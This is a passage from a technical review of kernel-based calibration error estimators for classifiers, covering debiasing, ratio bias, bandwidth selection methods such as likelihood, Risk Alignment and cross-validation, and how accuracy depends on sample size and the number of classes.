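The squared error expands to $f^2 - 2f\hat R + \hat R^2$, and only the last term needs correcting. For a prediction of 0.8, the result is $0.64 - 0.96 + 0.273 = -0.047$, compared with a plug-in value of 0.04. The corrected estimate is negative, although no squared error can be. Because the correction makes the estimate right on average, the corrected values for a calibrated model must average to zero, so some of them have to be negative. Setting each negative value to zero would bring back an upward bias. With several classes, one applies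 the correction to each class and adds up the results.

Similar corrections exist for bins. Kumar and colleagues subtract an estimate of the label noise from the squared gap in each bin. If the classifier outputs the same probability $s$ for all $n_m$ examples in bin $m$, this is the same as using only products of two different examples:

$$(\bar y_m - s)^2 - \frac{\bar y_m(1-\bar y_m)}{n_m-1} = \frac{1}{n_m(n_m-1)}\sum_{i\neq l}(y_i - s)(y_l - s) .$$

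They note that their estimator is "not completely unbiased". Given the evaluation inputs, its error terms average to zero only with high probability. Some condition is necessary because a bin with a single example contains no pair.

*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to continuous predictions and several classes. It multiplies the residuals (differences between labels and predictions) of different examples in the same bin. Because it compares each label with its own example's prediction, each residual of a calibrated model has mean zero, however wide the bin. The kernel correction above instead compares neighbours' labels with $f_j$, so a wide kernel can still make a calibrated model look miscalibrated.

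Lee and colleagues test calibration by comparing the estimate with the values it would take if the model were perfectly calibrated. One can do the same for a kernel estimate by repeatedly drawing new labels from the model's predictions and recomputing the estimate. The average of these values shows how much error the method would report for a calibrated model with the same predictions. Subtracting that average is only a rough correction if the model is miscalibrated, because the noise and smoothing bias then differ from those of a calibrated model.

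Gruber and Bach also multiply the residuals of two different examples, but they use the products to compare estimators. For two independent examples with predictions $f$ and $f'$, the average product is $\langle f - R,\, f' - R'\rangle$, which becomes the squared gap when the two predictions are equal. An estimator that predicts these products well on separate data should also estimate the calibration error well if $R$ changes continuously with the prediction.

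None of this helps with the $L_1$ error, because an absolute value cannot be expanded into products of labels, and even an unbiased $\hat R$ has an absolute gap that is positive on average. For the four neighbours and a calibrated model with $R = 0.8$, the average absolute gap for class 1 is 0.205. Popordanoska and colleagues say that their debiasing scheme covers $p = 1$ as well as $p = 2$, but for $p = 1$ it can correct only the ratio $\hat R$ inside the absolute value. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues say that the correction for squared error does not carry over directly to other proper calibration errors and leave this as an open problem.

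### The bias of a ratio

Both $\hat R$ and $\widehat{R^2}$ divide one random quantity by another. Even if the numerator and the denominator are right on average, their ratio generally is not. Let $A$ be the average of $k_i y_i$ and $B$ the average of $k_i$ over $n$ examples, with expected values $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. Let $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ be their relative deviations from those values, so that $A = \mu_A(1+\delta_A)$ and $B = \mu_B(1+\delta_B)$. Expanding $1/(1+\delta_B)$ as a geometric series gives

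$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{A}{B}\Big] = \frac{\mu_A}{\mu_B}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1+\delta_A)(1-\delta_B+\delta_B^2-\dots)\big] \approx \frac{\mu_A}{\mu_B}\Big(1 + \frac1n\Big[\frac{\mathrm{Var}(k)}{\mu_B^2} - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(k,\,ky)}{\mu_A\,\mu_B}\Big]\Big) .$$

The terms with a single $\delta$ average to zero, and the products of two $\delta$s are of order $1/n$. Popordanoska and colleagues prove the same rate for $\widehat{R^2}$, so they call that estimator only partially debiased.

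The bracket is zero if $R$ is constant across the neighbourhood, because then $\mu_A = R\,\mu_B$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(k, ky) = R\,\mathrm{Var}(k)$, and the two terms cancel. The ratio bias therefore arises only when $R$ varies within the kernel's reach, and it is usually much smaller than the bias from label noise.

To remove it, Popordanoska and colleagues estimate the terms in the bracket from the data and subtract them. These estimates are also ratios, with a bias of order $1/n$. Because they are multiplied by $1/n$, their bias would leave an error of order $1/n^2$ in the result if uncorrected, so the scheme corrects them too. It also subtracts the $1/n^2$ terms of the original series, which need no further correction. According to the paper, the remaining bias is of order $1/n^2$. The version for $\widehat{R^2}$ follows the same steps but has six groups of terms, because both the numerator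 and the denominator are sums over pairs.

These rates hold for a fixed bandwidth $h$ and describe the distance to $\mu_A/\mu_B$, the value that the kernel estimate would approach with unlimited data at that bandwidth. The smoothing bias, which separates $\mu_A/\mu_B$ from $R$, does not depend on $n$, and the series correction does not change it. Shrinking $h$ to reduce this bias makes $\mathrm{Var}(k)/\mu_B^2$ grow roughly like $h^{-(K-1)/2}$. The ratio bias then depends on the number of examples to which the kernel gives appreciable weight, which can be far smaller than $n$.

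With many classes the series becomes unreliable, because it converges only if $\delta_B$ lies between −1 and 1. In the earlier example with ten classes, 10,000 evenly spread predictions and $h = 0.01$, the standard deviation of $\delta_B$ is about 0.7 at the centre of the simplex, so $\delta_B$ sometimes falls outside this range.

Popordanoska and colleagues tested the series correction on synthetic two-class data. They distorted calibrated predictions with a sigmoid function and estimated $R^2$ at a prediction of 0.17 using the formula for $\widehat{R^2}$, with and without the correction. They repeated this 10,000 times for each sample size, from 32 to 16,384 examples. They computed the reference value by applying the partially debiased formula to 100 million examples. The published plot covers only values from about 0.091 to 0.096, so the correction can't have changed the average estimate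 by more than about 5%, even in the smallest samples.

The bandwidth in this test was 0.5, whereas Popordanoska and colleagues typically used 0.001 or 0.0001 on a three-class problem with real images. At this bandwidth, an example with a prediction of 0.5 has 47% of the weight of one at 0.17, so the estimate averages labels over much of the interval. This makes the denominator unusually stable, which favours a series expansion. The reference value used the same bandwidth, so it has the same smoothing bias. The test can therefore show that the correction reduces ratio bias under easy conditions, but not that it brings the estimate closer to the true $R^2$.

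Few published results are likely to depend on the series correction. Popordanoska and colleagues used the version of the estimator that they call biased in all their training experiments. Popordanoska's code contains only the plain leave-one-out ratio, without the series correction or the formula for $\widehat{R^2}$, so the squared errors it computes still contain the full bias from label noise.

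## Choosing the bandwidth

The bandwidth $h$ controls how many labels effectively enter each $\hat R$. The choice of $h$ can change the reported calibration error by a factor of ten or more, and no value suits every data set.

### Too narrow and too wide

The table shows leave-one-out estimates of the average squared calibration error for class 1, using a query-centred Beta kernel and 1,000 evenly spread predictions from a two-class model. The model is perfectly calibrated, so the true error is zero and every entry is bias. The two middle columns follow from the variance and bias formulas given earlier.

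| Bandwidth $h$ | From label noise | From smoothing | Reported squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.011 | 0.0000 | 0.011 |
| 0.001 | 0.0035 | 0.0000 | 0.0035 |
| 0.01 | 0.0011 | 0.0000 | 0.0011 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0023 | 0.0028 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0370 | 0.037 |

At small bandwidths, the estimated error is almost entirely label noise, and it approaches 0.167 as $h$ shrinks. The best bandwidth here is about 0.023, which still gives an estimate of 0.0009 instead of zero.

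As the bandwidth grows, every $\hat R$ approaches the overall class frequencies, and the reported squared error approaches the average squared distance between the predictions and those frequencies, which is 0.083 in this example. This limit depends only on how spread out the predictions are, so shuffling the labels would not change it.

Smoothing makes the true frequencies look less extreme, so it makes models look more overconfident. This raises the reported error of a calibrated or overconfident model but can lower that of an underconfident one. Suppose a model predicts 0.6 for half the inputs and 0.4 for the other half, while the true frequencies are 0.8 and 0.2, so the true gap is 0.2 everywhere. If the kernel gives one third of the weight to examples from the other half, $\hat R$ is 0.6 and 0.4, and the model looks perfectly calibrated. With a wider kernel, $\hat R$ is 0.5 everywhere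 and the reported gap is 0.1.

### Leave-one-out likelihood

The standard way to choose $h$ treats the problem as density estimation. Popordanoska and colleagues adopted it from a 1976 paper by Robert Duin. For each candidate $h$, one estimates the density at every prediction from all the other predictions,

$$\hat p_{-j}(f_j; h) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i\neq j} k_h(f_j, f_i),$$

and picks the $h$ that maximises the log-likelihood $\sum_j \log \hat p_{-j}(f_j; h)$. As a program:

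1. List $m$ candidate bandwidths, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.
2. For each candidate, compute the logarithms of all $n^2$ kernel values and set the diagonal to minus infinity.
3. Add up the kernel values in each row, take the logarithm, subtract $\log(n-1)$, and sum the results over the rows.
4. Keep the candidate with the largest sum. If it lies at either end of the list, extend the list and repeat.

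Step 2 needs the full Dirichlet density, including the factor $\Gamma(1/h + K)$. That factor cancels in $\hat R$, but it changes with $h$, so leaving it out would distort the comparison between candidate bandwidths.

Comparing $m$ candidate bandwidths on $n$ examples takes on the order of $m n^2$ kernel evaluations, or 2 billion for 20 candidates and 10,000 examples. The matrix product of the predictions with their logarithms does not depend on $h$, so the program computes it once and divides it by each candidate.

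Berta and colleagues reduce computation by choosing $h$ on a random subsample of 2,000 predictions. They consider 15 values from $10^{-5}$ to 0.1 and five more from 0.2 to 1. A bandwidth chosen on a subsample tends to be too wide for the full data, because the best $h$ shrinks like $n^{-2/(K+3)}$. For two classes, the best value for 2,000 examples is about 1.9 times the best value for 10,000. The mismatch is larger in training, where the estimator uses only one batch at a time. The best bandwidth for a batch of 128 examples is almost six times the best bandwidth for a test set of 10,000 when there are two classes, and about twice as wide when there are ten.

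### Why likelihood can choose badly

The likelihood is computed without the labels, so it measures only how well the kernels estimate the density of the predictions. The calibration error depends on how well they estimate $R$, and a bandwidth that is good for the density can be poor for $R$.

The evenly spread predictions above are an extreme case. Their density is flat, and the flattest possible kernel reproduces it exactly, so the likelihood is on average highest at an infinite bandwidth, where $\hat R$ is useless. If the candidate bandwidths go up to 1, this method would typically choose 1 or a value near it, and the calibrated model would appear to have a squared error of up to 0.037.

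Real networks usually cause the opposite problem. Their predictions form sharp peaks near the corners of the simplex, and only narrow kernels can reproduce them. But $R$ may be smooth there. For a calibrated model, $R$ is a straight line no matter how uneven the density is.

Near-identical predictions make this worse. If a prediction has an exact duplicate, the estimated density there includes the full height of the duplicate's kernel. As $h$ shrinks, that height grows like $h^{-(K-1)/2}$ inside the simplex and like $h^{-(K-1)}$ at a corner. With ten classes, dividing $h$ by ten adds about 10 to the log-likelihood for each duplicated prediction in the interior and about 21 for each one at a corner. Confident networks can produce many duplicates through rounding.

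Isolated predictions favour a larger $h$. If the Kullback-Leibler divergence to the nearest neighbour is $D$, the log-density falls by roughly $D/h$. With $D = 0.01$ and $h = 0.0001$, this reduction is 100, which offsets the gain from about ten interior duplicates. The chosen $h$ therefore depends on the balance between duplicates and outliers and has little to do with the smoothness of $R$.

In practice, the bandwidth selected by likelihood is usually too narrow. Zhou and colleagues found that selecting by likelihood gave "pathologically small bandwidths" as the sample grew. The best $h$ also shrinks as the sample grows, so some decrease is correct, but in their plots the estimated $R$ had sharp spikes where the true curve was smooth. Berta and colleagues tuned the kernel estimator by likelihood on multiclass problems with a known calibration error, and it overestimated that error in 99%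 of their tests. Noise in $\hat R$ would cause this, although oversmoothing can also raise the estimate.

Other density-based rules have similar problems. Least-squares cross-validation estimates the integrated squared error of the density. *A Fast, Closed-Form Bandwidth Selector for the Beta Kernel Density Estimator* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) describes it as unstable and prone to undersmoothing. The method also requires integrating over the simplex. For three classes, *Dirichlet kernel density estimation on the simplex with missing data* evaluates this integral on a grid that stays 0.01 away from the edges. Such a grid would miss the region that holds most of a confident network's predictions.

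Hallberg Szabadváry proposes fitting a Beta distribution to the mean and variance of the predictions, then using a formula to compute the best bandwidth for that distribution without a search. The formula is over 35,000 times faster than numerical optimisation, but it applies to a modified Beta kernel and requires both fitted parameters to exceed 1.5. If a parameter is 0.5 or less, the squared density has an infinite integral, so there is no finite squared error to minimise and the method uses a rule of thumb instead. When predictions average 0.5, this happens once their standard deviation reaches about 0.35, which a two-class network easily exceeds if it puts half its predictions near 0 and half near 1.

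### Risk Alignment

Zhou and colleagues proposed a method that does use the labels, called Risk Alignment. It relies on the decomposition of a proper score's average loss into calibration error and refinement. For two classes and the Brier score, counting class 1 only, $\hat R$ gives a reconstructed loss for each example:

$$\hat r_j(h) = \underbrace{(\hat R_{-j} - f_j)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\hat R_{-j}(1-\hat R_{-j})}_{\text{refinement}} .$$

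The observed loss is $r_j = (y_j - f_j)^2$. Risk Alignment picks the candidate $h$ that minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^n \big|\hat r_j(h) - r_j\big|^p ,$$

with $p = 2$ in the synthetic experiments. For class-wise error, the authors choose a separate $h$ for each class. For canonical error, they choose one $h$ for the whole simplex. The cost is again of order $n^2$ per candidate.

Zhou and colleagues argue that noise in $\hat R$ shifts part of the average loss from refinement to calibration error, so it cancels when the two are added. This leaves an average error of $(1-2f)\,b$ in the reconstructed loss, where $b$ is the smoothing bias of $\hat R$. They conclude that matching this loss to the observed one selects a bandwidth with little bias, and that the variance does not affect the choice.

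The paper drops the $b^2$ terms because it takes the bias $b$ to be of order $h^2$, where $h$ is the bandwidth. That is the textbook order for symmetric kernels, but with a Dirichlet kernel the bias is of order $h$. The error does not affect the sum, because the $b^2$ terms cancel exactly.

### Risk Alignment as weighted cross-validation

The cancellation is correct, but it does not describe what the method minimises. Expanding both losses, and using $y_j^2 = y_j$ for 0/1 labels, gives

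$$\hat r_j = f_j^2 + (1-2f_j)\hat R_{-j}, \qquad r_j = f_j^2 + (1-2f_j)\,y_j ,$$

and therefore

$$\hat r_j - r_j = (1-2f_j)\,(\hat R_{-j} - y_j).$$

This is exact for every example. In the earlier case with four neighbours, the prediction was 0.8 and $\hat R$ was 0.6. If the example's own label is 1, the reconstructed loss is $0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28$ and the observed loss is 0.04, so the difference is 0.24, which equals $(1-1.6)(0.6-1)$.

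With $p = 2$, Risk Alignment minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^n (1-2f_j)^2\,(\hat R_{-j} - y_j)^2 .$$

This is ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation of $\hat R$ as a forecast of the label, with weights, although Zhou and colleagues say that their method avoids the computationally intensive cross-validation that earlier work needed. Their method takes little computation because leaving out an example only means setting one kernel weight to zero.

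At a given prediction, the average of each term is

$$(1-2f)^2\big[R(1-R) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat R) + b^2\big].$$

The method penalises variance as well as bias, because random errors cancel in the average of $\hat r_j - r_j$ but not in the average of $(\hat r_j - r_j)^2$.

The method depends on this penalty on variance. A criterion that measured only bias could not rule out a tiny $h$, because the nearest neighbour's label has almost no smoothing bias. Setting $p = 1$ would create this problem because, for a 0/1 label, the average of $|\hat R - y|$ is $R + (1-2R)\,\mathbb{E}[\hat R]$, which has no variance term. A bandwidth small enough to remove the bias would then score as well as any wider one, however noisy its estimates.

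Some predictions have such small weights that they hardly count. The table shows the weights for the Brier score and for log loss. For log loss, the same calculation gives the weight $\big(\log\frac{1-f}{f}\big)^2$.

| Prediction $f$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier weight | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Log-loss weight | 0 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 21 |

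A prediction of 0.5 provides no information about the bandwidth $h$, because its Brier loss is 0.25 whichever class occurs and its reconstructed loss is also 0.25 for any $\hat R$. By contrast, noisy labels inflate the squared calibration error most at uncertain predictions. With log loss, the weights are unbounded, so a few very confident mistakes can determine the chosen bandwidth.

For any number of classes and any proper score that belongs to a convex function $F$, the terms $F(\hat R)$ cancel and leave

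$$\hat r_j - r_j = -\big\langle \nabla F(f_j),\; \hat R_{-j} - y_j\big\rangle .$$

For the Brier score this is $-2\langle f_j, \hat R_{-j} - y_j\rangle$, which measures only the component of the error along $f_j$. If the forecast is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for dry, rainy and snowy weather, the estimates (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0, 0.3) give the same reconstructed loss, because both have an inner product of 0.59 with the forecast. The criterion therefore does not test whether $\hat R$ divides the remaining probability correctly between rain and snow, although canonical calibration depends on this division. When one class has nearly all the probability, the criterion tests little more than the estimated frequency of that class.

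This is less of a problem because the method chooses only one number, and a bandwidth that gives good estimates along $f$ may also work in other directions. It may not, for example, if $R$ changes more quickly in the directions that the criterion does not check.

### Unweighted cross-validation

The obvious alternative is to drop the weights and minimise

$$\mathrm{CV}(h) = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \lVert\hat R_{-j} - y_j\rVert_2^2 .$$

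Its average over repeated samples is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1 - \lVert R\rVert_2^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\lVert\hat R - R\rVert_2^2 .$$

The first term is the refinement, which does not depend on $h$. Minimising $\mathrm{CV}(h)$ therefore aims for the smallest average squared error of $\hat R$ over all directions and predictions. For confident two-class models, most Brier weights are close to 1, so Risk Alignment and unweighted cross-validation should choose similar bandwidths. The bandwidths can differ more when many predictions are uncertain or there are several classes. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the two methods, so their experiments don't show whether the weights help.

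In unweighted cross-validation, the classifier's average Brier score minus $\mathrm{CV}(h)$ is the improvement from replacing each prediction with $\hat R_{-j}$. At a fixed $h$, this improvement is on average no larger than the true squared calibration error, as Berta and colleagues show for any recalibration tested on labels it has not used. Minimising $\mathrm{CV}(h)$ selects the largest of these lower bounds, which introduces a small upward bias.

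Label noise makes the choice of bandwidth uncertain. In the example with 1,000 evenly spread predictions, the criterion for class 1 averages 0.1678 at $h = 0.01$, 0.1676 at the best bandwidth of 0.023, and 0.1695 at 0.1. Chance can easily reverse the order of the first two, and sometimes that of the last two. The reported calibration errors at these bandwidths are 0.0011, 0.0009 and 0.0028, so the reported error can differ threefold between bandwidths with nearly equal criterion values.

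If a model is miscalibrated, the bandwidth that minimizes $\lVert\hat R - R\rVert_2^2$ is not the best one for measuring its miscalibration, even if that quantity could be estimated perfectly. The reported error contains the variance and squared bias of $\hat R$, which are all that remain for a calibrated model, but also the term $2(R-f)\,b$ from the previous section. With a gap $|R-f|$ of 0.1 and a smoothing bias $|b|$ of 0.01, this term is 0.002 in absolute value, twenty times $b^2$. It adds to the variance if the model is overconfident, so a somewhat narrower kernel would be better. If the model is underconfident, the term offsets some of the variance, and a wider kernel would be better.

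### Tests with a known calibration error

Zhou and colleagues compared Risk Alignment with likelihood on synthetic data with 4, 8, 16 and 32 classes. They drew 20,000 probability vectors uniformly from the simplex, sharpened them by temperature scaling in some designs, and drew a label from each. They then sharpened the vectors to make the predictions overconfident. They searched the same list of bandwidths with both methods. The table shows the average absolute error of the canonical estimates in one of the four designs, where the labels were drawn from the unsharpened vectors and the final temperature was 0.8.

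| Classes | Squared error, likelihood | Squared error, Risk Alignment | Kullback-Leibler, likelihood | Kullback-Leibler, Risk Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.017 | 0.0005 | 0.039 | 0.007 |
| 8 | 0.074 | 0.006 | 0.240 | 0.062 |
| 16 | 0.067 | 0.020 | 0.631 | 0.233 |
| 32 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.719 | 0.513 |

Risk Alignment was better than likelihood in every row, and also on both canonical errors in the other three designs. The largest difference in squared error came with 16 classes and a stronger distortion, where likelihood was off by 0.269 and Risk Alignment by 0.014. With four classes, a plain grid with ten bins per probability estimated the squared error better than the likelihood-tuned kernel did in three of the four designs.

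But the results for 32 classes are poor in absolute terms. The way the predictions are generated implies that the true squared error in the table's design is below 0.003. Risk Alignment was off by 0.033, so an estimator that always reported zero would have been more than ten times as accurate. The true Kullback-Leibler value is about 0.02, and Risk Alignment was off by 0.513 on average. Kernel ridge regression, a rival method, estimated squared error more accurately than Risk Alignment with 16 and 32 classes in all four designs.

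Class-wise errors are easier to estimate because each kernel covers only an interval. In the same design, the average miss for the squared class-wise error was:

| Classes | 20 equal-width bins | Likelihood | Risk Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0030 | 0.0047 | 0.0010 |
| 8 | 0.0056 | 0.0077 | 0.0021 |
| 16 | 0.0100 | 0.0102 | 0.0034 |
| 32 | 0.0147 | 0.0101 | 0.0038 |

With up to 16 classes, the likelihood-tuned kernel was less accurate than binning. Risk Alignment was the most accurate of the three methods at every number of classes, but with 32 classes its estimation error still exceeded the true value, since the class-wise squared calibration error cannot be larger than the canonical one.

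The authors write that Risk Alignment had the lowest class-wise error in every scenario, but in their results for four classes and the strongest distortion, equal-width bins missed the squared error by 0.0018 and Risk Alignment by 0.0023. All four designs use only overconfident models with a smooth $R$.

### Tests on real classifiers

The real-data experiments cover 16 classifiers, including image networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet, and language models that predict star ratings from Amazon reviews. Zhou and colleagues took samples of 20,000 examples and measured how far each class-wise estimate was from a reference value. The table shows one model per data set.

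| Data and model | 15 equal-width bins | Likelihood | Risk Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.0006 | 0.0115 | 0.0010 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 0.0036 | 0.0476 | 0.0082 |
| Amazon, BERT | 0.0207 | 0.0085 | 0.0038 |
| ImageNet, ViT-Small | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.055 |

These errors are sums over classes, so they are larger for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Risk Alignment was closer to the reference than likelihood was for all 16 classifiers. Equal-width bins were closer than either for VGG16 on both CIFAR data sets.

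However, nobody knows the true calibration error of these networks. The class-wise reference values come from Risk Alignment itself, applied to the largest available pool of data. The test therefore measures how well an estimate from 20,000 examples agrees with a Risk Alignment estimate from more examples. Any bias the method has at both sample sizes cancels out. The samples also came from the same pool, so they share labels with the reference. This gives Risk Alignment an advantage, which makes the two cases where bins won more notable.

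For the CIFAR data sets, the pool combined training and test images, and the networks had been trained on most of them. The reference is a valid target for comparing estimators, but it does not describe the networks' calibration on new images. For canonical squared error, the authors used kernel ridge regression for the reference and left out ImageNet because 1,000 classes were too many.

The evidence that Risk Alignment chooses better bandwidths than likelihood comes mainly from the synthetic tests, where it is strong for up to about eight classes. There is no comparable evidence that Risk Alignment beats unweighted cross-validation.

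### How the bandwidth affects rankings

The bandwidth can even change which of two models appears better calibrated. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, compared recalibration methods for an image network on ImageNet. They estimated top-label squared error with a Gaussian kernel and varied its width from 0.01 to 0.25. Widths from 0.01 to 0.05 seemed to work best. At widths of 0.1 and 0.25, the ranking of the methods changed.

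The shape of the kernel mattered less than the bandwidth. Replacing the Gaussian with the Epanechnikov kernel, a parabola that is zero beyond one bandwidth, changed the reported errors but not the ranking. Chidambaram and Ge judged the bandwidths by looking at the resulting diagrams, because the true calibration error was unknown.

Gaussian widths are on a different scale from $h$ in a Dirichlet kernel, and the conversion depends on the prediction. At a prediction of 0.5, a Gaussian width of 0.05 corresponds to a Beta kernel with $h = 0.01$, and a width of 0.01 corresponds to $h = 0.0004$. At a prediction of 0.9, a width of 0.05 corresponds to $h = 0.028$. After conversion, the recommended range of widths overlaps with the $h$ values of 0.0001 to 0.01 that are typical for Dirichlet kernels. However, that range applies to one probability and tens of thousands of images, so it is not a default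 for canonical calibration.

If $h$ is chosen separately for each model, part of an apparent change in calibration may come from the change in $h$. For example, temperature scaling changes the density of the predictions, so the bandwidth chosen by likelihood will generally differ before and after scaling.

### Reporting a kernel estimate

No selection method is reliable enough to justify reporting a single number without its bandwidth. A reader can judge a kernel estimate if the report follows these steps:

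1. Fix the selection rule before looking at the calibration errors. Cross-validation, with or without weights, is a better default than likelihood because it tests $\hat R$ against labels.
2. Choose $h$ on separate data where possible, as Chidambaram and Ge also suggest. This matters most for rules that use labels, since otherwise the same labels determine both the bandwidth and the result. If the selection set is much smaller than the evaluation set, the chosen $h$ will tend to be too wide.
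3. State $h$, the kernel, whether the query or the data point sets its parameters, the number of examples and the distance used.
4. Show the estimate over a range of bandwidths, for example from a tenth of the chosen value to ten times that value. A stable estimate is more credible than one that keeps falling as $h$ grows, which suggests that label noise still dominates.
5. At each bandwidth, also show the average estimate for labels redrawn from the model's own predictions, as a baseline.
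6. When comparing models, plot their curves over the same bandwidths, and say so if the ranking changes within the range.

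## How accuracy depends on sample size and the number of classes

With two classes, 10,000 examples are enough for a fairly accurate kernel estimate, but with ten classes the value of $\hat R$ at an uncertain prediction can depend on only about two of their labels. The published guarantees do not reflect this difference.

### What the consistency result guarantees

Popordanoska and colleagues show that, for a fixed classifier whose predictions have a Lipschitz density, the estimate converges to the true $L_p$ calibration error as the number of test examples $n$ goes to infinity. The bandwidth $h$ must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that the number of examples within the kernel's reach, which is of order $n h^{(K-1)/2}$, keeps growing.

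*How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a weaker condition for the $L_1$ error of a single probability. Its estimator smooths the classifier's raw score (the logit) instead of the probability, so the density of scores within each class only has to be continuous almost everywhere. Many confident networks can meet this condition, because a smooth density of scores can become an unbounded density of probabilities near 0 and 1. The result covers two-class and top-label calibration but not canonical calibration.

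Consistency guarantees accuracy only in the limit, not at any particular sample size. The $n$ needed for a given accuracy depends on how steep the densities and $R$ are, which is unknown. The proof also assumes that the bandwidths are chosen in advance, so it does not cover bandwidths chosen from the data by likelihood or cross-validation. The limit is irrelevant in training, because the batch size stays at 64 or 128 examples.

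Popordanoska and colleagues list inconsistency among the faults of binned estimators. This is true of fixed bins, and a kernel with a fixed bandwidth is inconsistent for the same reason. Huang and colleagues, for example, evaluate recalibration methods using the official code with its default fixed bandwidth of $h = 1$. At that bandwidth, if a two-class model is calibrated and its predictions are evenly spread, $\hat R$ at a prediction of 0.90 converges to 0.66 instead of the correct 0.90 as the sample grows.

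### Fixed and shrinking bandwidths

The 2022 paper also states that the estimator converges at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, with a bias of order $1/n$ before correction. If this were true in general, four times as much data would halve the error for any number of classes. But these rates hold only at a fixed bandwidth. With $d = K-1$ for the dimension of the simplex, and assuming that $R$ and the density are smooth, the argument runs as follows:

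1. Hold $h$ fixed. The numerator and denominator of $\hat R$ are averages over the examples, so each differs from its expected value by an amount of order $n^{-1/2}$. Their ratio converges at the same rate, with a bias of order $1/n$.
2. The limit of this ratio is a smoothed version of $R$. It differs from $R$ by an amount of order $h$, however large $n$ is.
3. To remove that difference, $h$ has to shrink as $n$ grows. A narrower kernel reaches fewer examples, so the random error of $\hat R$ is of order $(n h^{d/2})^{-1/2}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$.
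4. The total error of $\hat R$ is therefore of order $h + (n h^{d/2})^{-1/2}$. It is smallest when $h$ is proportional to $n^{-2/(d+4)}$, and it then shrinks like $n^{-2/(d+4)}$. That is $n^{-2/5}$ for two classes, $n^{-1/3}$ for three and $n^{-2/13}$ for ten.

The table shows the effect for the previous section's calibrated two-class model, whose predictions are evenly spread. Each entry is the average estimate of the squared error for class 1, in millionths, and the true value is zero.

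| Examples | $h = 0.1$ | $h = 0.01$ | Best $h$ for each sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,800 | 1,100 | 890 |
| 10,000 | 2,400 | 140 | 140 |
| 100,000 | 2,300 | 43 | 23 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,300 | 33 | 3.6 |

With a fixed bandwidth, the estimate soon stops improving as the sample grows. At $h = 0.1$, increasing the sample from 10,000 to a million examples barely reduces the error.

The calibration error is an average over many predictions, and this recovers part of the lost speed, because the noise in $\hat R$ at different predictions partly cancels. For the squared error of a miscalibrated classifier, the plug-in estimate is off by an amount of order

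$$h + \frac{1}{n h^{d/2}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt n} .$$

The first term comes from smoothing, the second from the variance of $\hat R$, and the third from the finite sample of predictions and labels. Setting $h$ proportional to $n^{-2/(d+2)}$, which is narrower than the best bandwidth for $\hat R$ itself, makes the first two terms of order $n^{-2/(d+2)}$. With two or three classes, this is no slower than $n^{-1/2}$, so the published rate is attainable. The rate drops to $n^{-2/5}$ with four classes and $n^{-2/11}$ with ten.

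Because absolute gaps cannot cancel, the estimated $L_1$ error of a calibrated classifier converges only as fast as $\hat R$, which is slower than $n^{-1/2}$ even with two classes. Popordanoska and colleagues report the $L_1$ error for canonical calibration.

Most of the later work does not solve this problem. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues extend both rates to all proper calibration errors. Their derivation takes the squared bias of $\hat R$ to be of order $n^{-2}$ and its variance of order $1/n$, but the bias term omits the smoothing bias and the variance rate holds only at a fixed bandwidth. Gruber and Bach note that the estimator converges with infinite data but that the best kernel and bandwidth for finite data remain unclear. Chidambaram and colleagues do separate the estimation error from the smoothing bias. For noise of width $\sigma$ added to the logit, they show that the estimate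 approaches a smoothed calibration error at the rate $1/\sqrt{n\sigma}$. They also show that the smoothed error approaches the true one if $\sigma$ goes to zero more slowly than $1/n$, but they give no rate for this convergence.

Popordanoska and colleagues also checked their convergence rate on 120 networks trained on three classes of CIFAR-10. The distance between the estimate and a reference value shrank at close to $n^{-1/2}$. But the reference was the same kernel estimate computed from 3,000 test examples, so it also had smoothing bias. CIFAR-10 has 3,000 test images for three classes, so the smaller samples were presumably subsets of the reference sample. The estimate from a growing subset must approach the estimate from the full set, even if neither is near the true calibration error.

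### Data needs by number of classes

The mean squared errors of the density estimate and $\hat R$ shrink like $n^{-4/(d+4)}$ when the underlying functions have two derivatives. Reducing them tenfold therefore takes $10^{(d+4)/4}$ times as much data.

The consistency result assumes only that the density is Lipschitz. Under that assumption, according to *Minimax properties of Dirichlet kernel density estimators*, the best possible worst-case rate for the mean squared error is $n^{-2/(d+2)}$, so reducing the error tenfold takes $10^{(d+2)/2}$ times as much data.

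These factors describe only how fast the error falls, so the last column of the table gives a baseline for the noise. It shows $1/S$, the number of equally weighted labels that would be as noisy as $\hat R$ at the centre of the simplex. It assumes 10,000 evenly spread predictions and a query-centred kernel with $h = 0.01$.

| Classes | Data for a tenfold cut, two derivatives | Data for a tenfold cut, Lipschitz only | Effective labels from 10,000 examples |
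|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 times | 32 times | 1,750 |
| 3 | 32 times | 100 times | 470 |
| 5 | 100 times | 1,000 times | 60 |
| 8 | 560 times | 32,000 times | 6 |
| 10 | 1,800 times | 320,000 times | 2 |

Cutting the mean squared error tenfold reduces the typical error by a factor of 3.2. Reducing the typical error tenfold requires squaring the factors in the table, which means about 3 million times as much data with ten classes and two derivatives.

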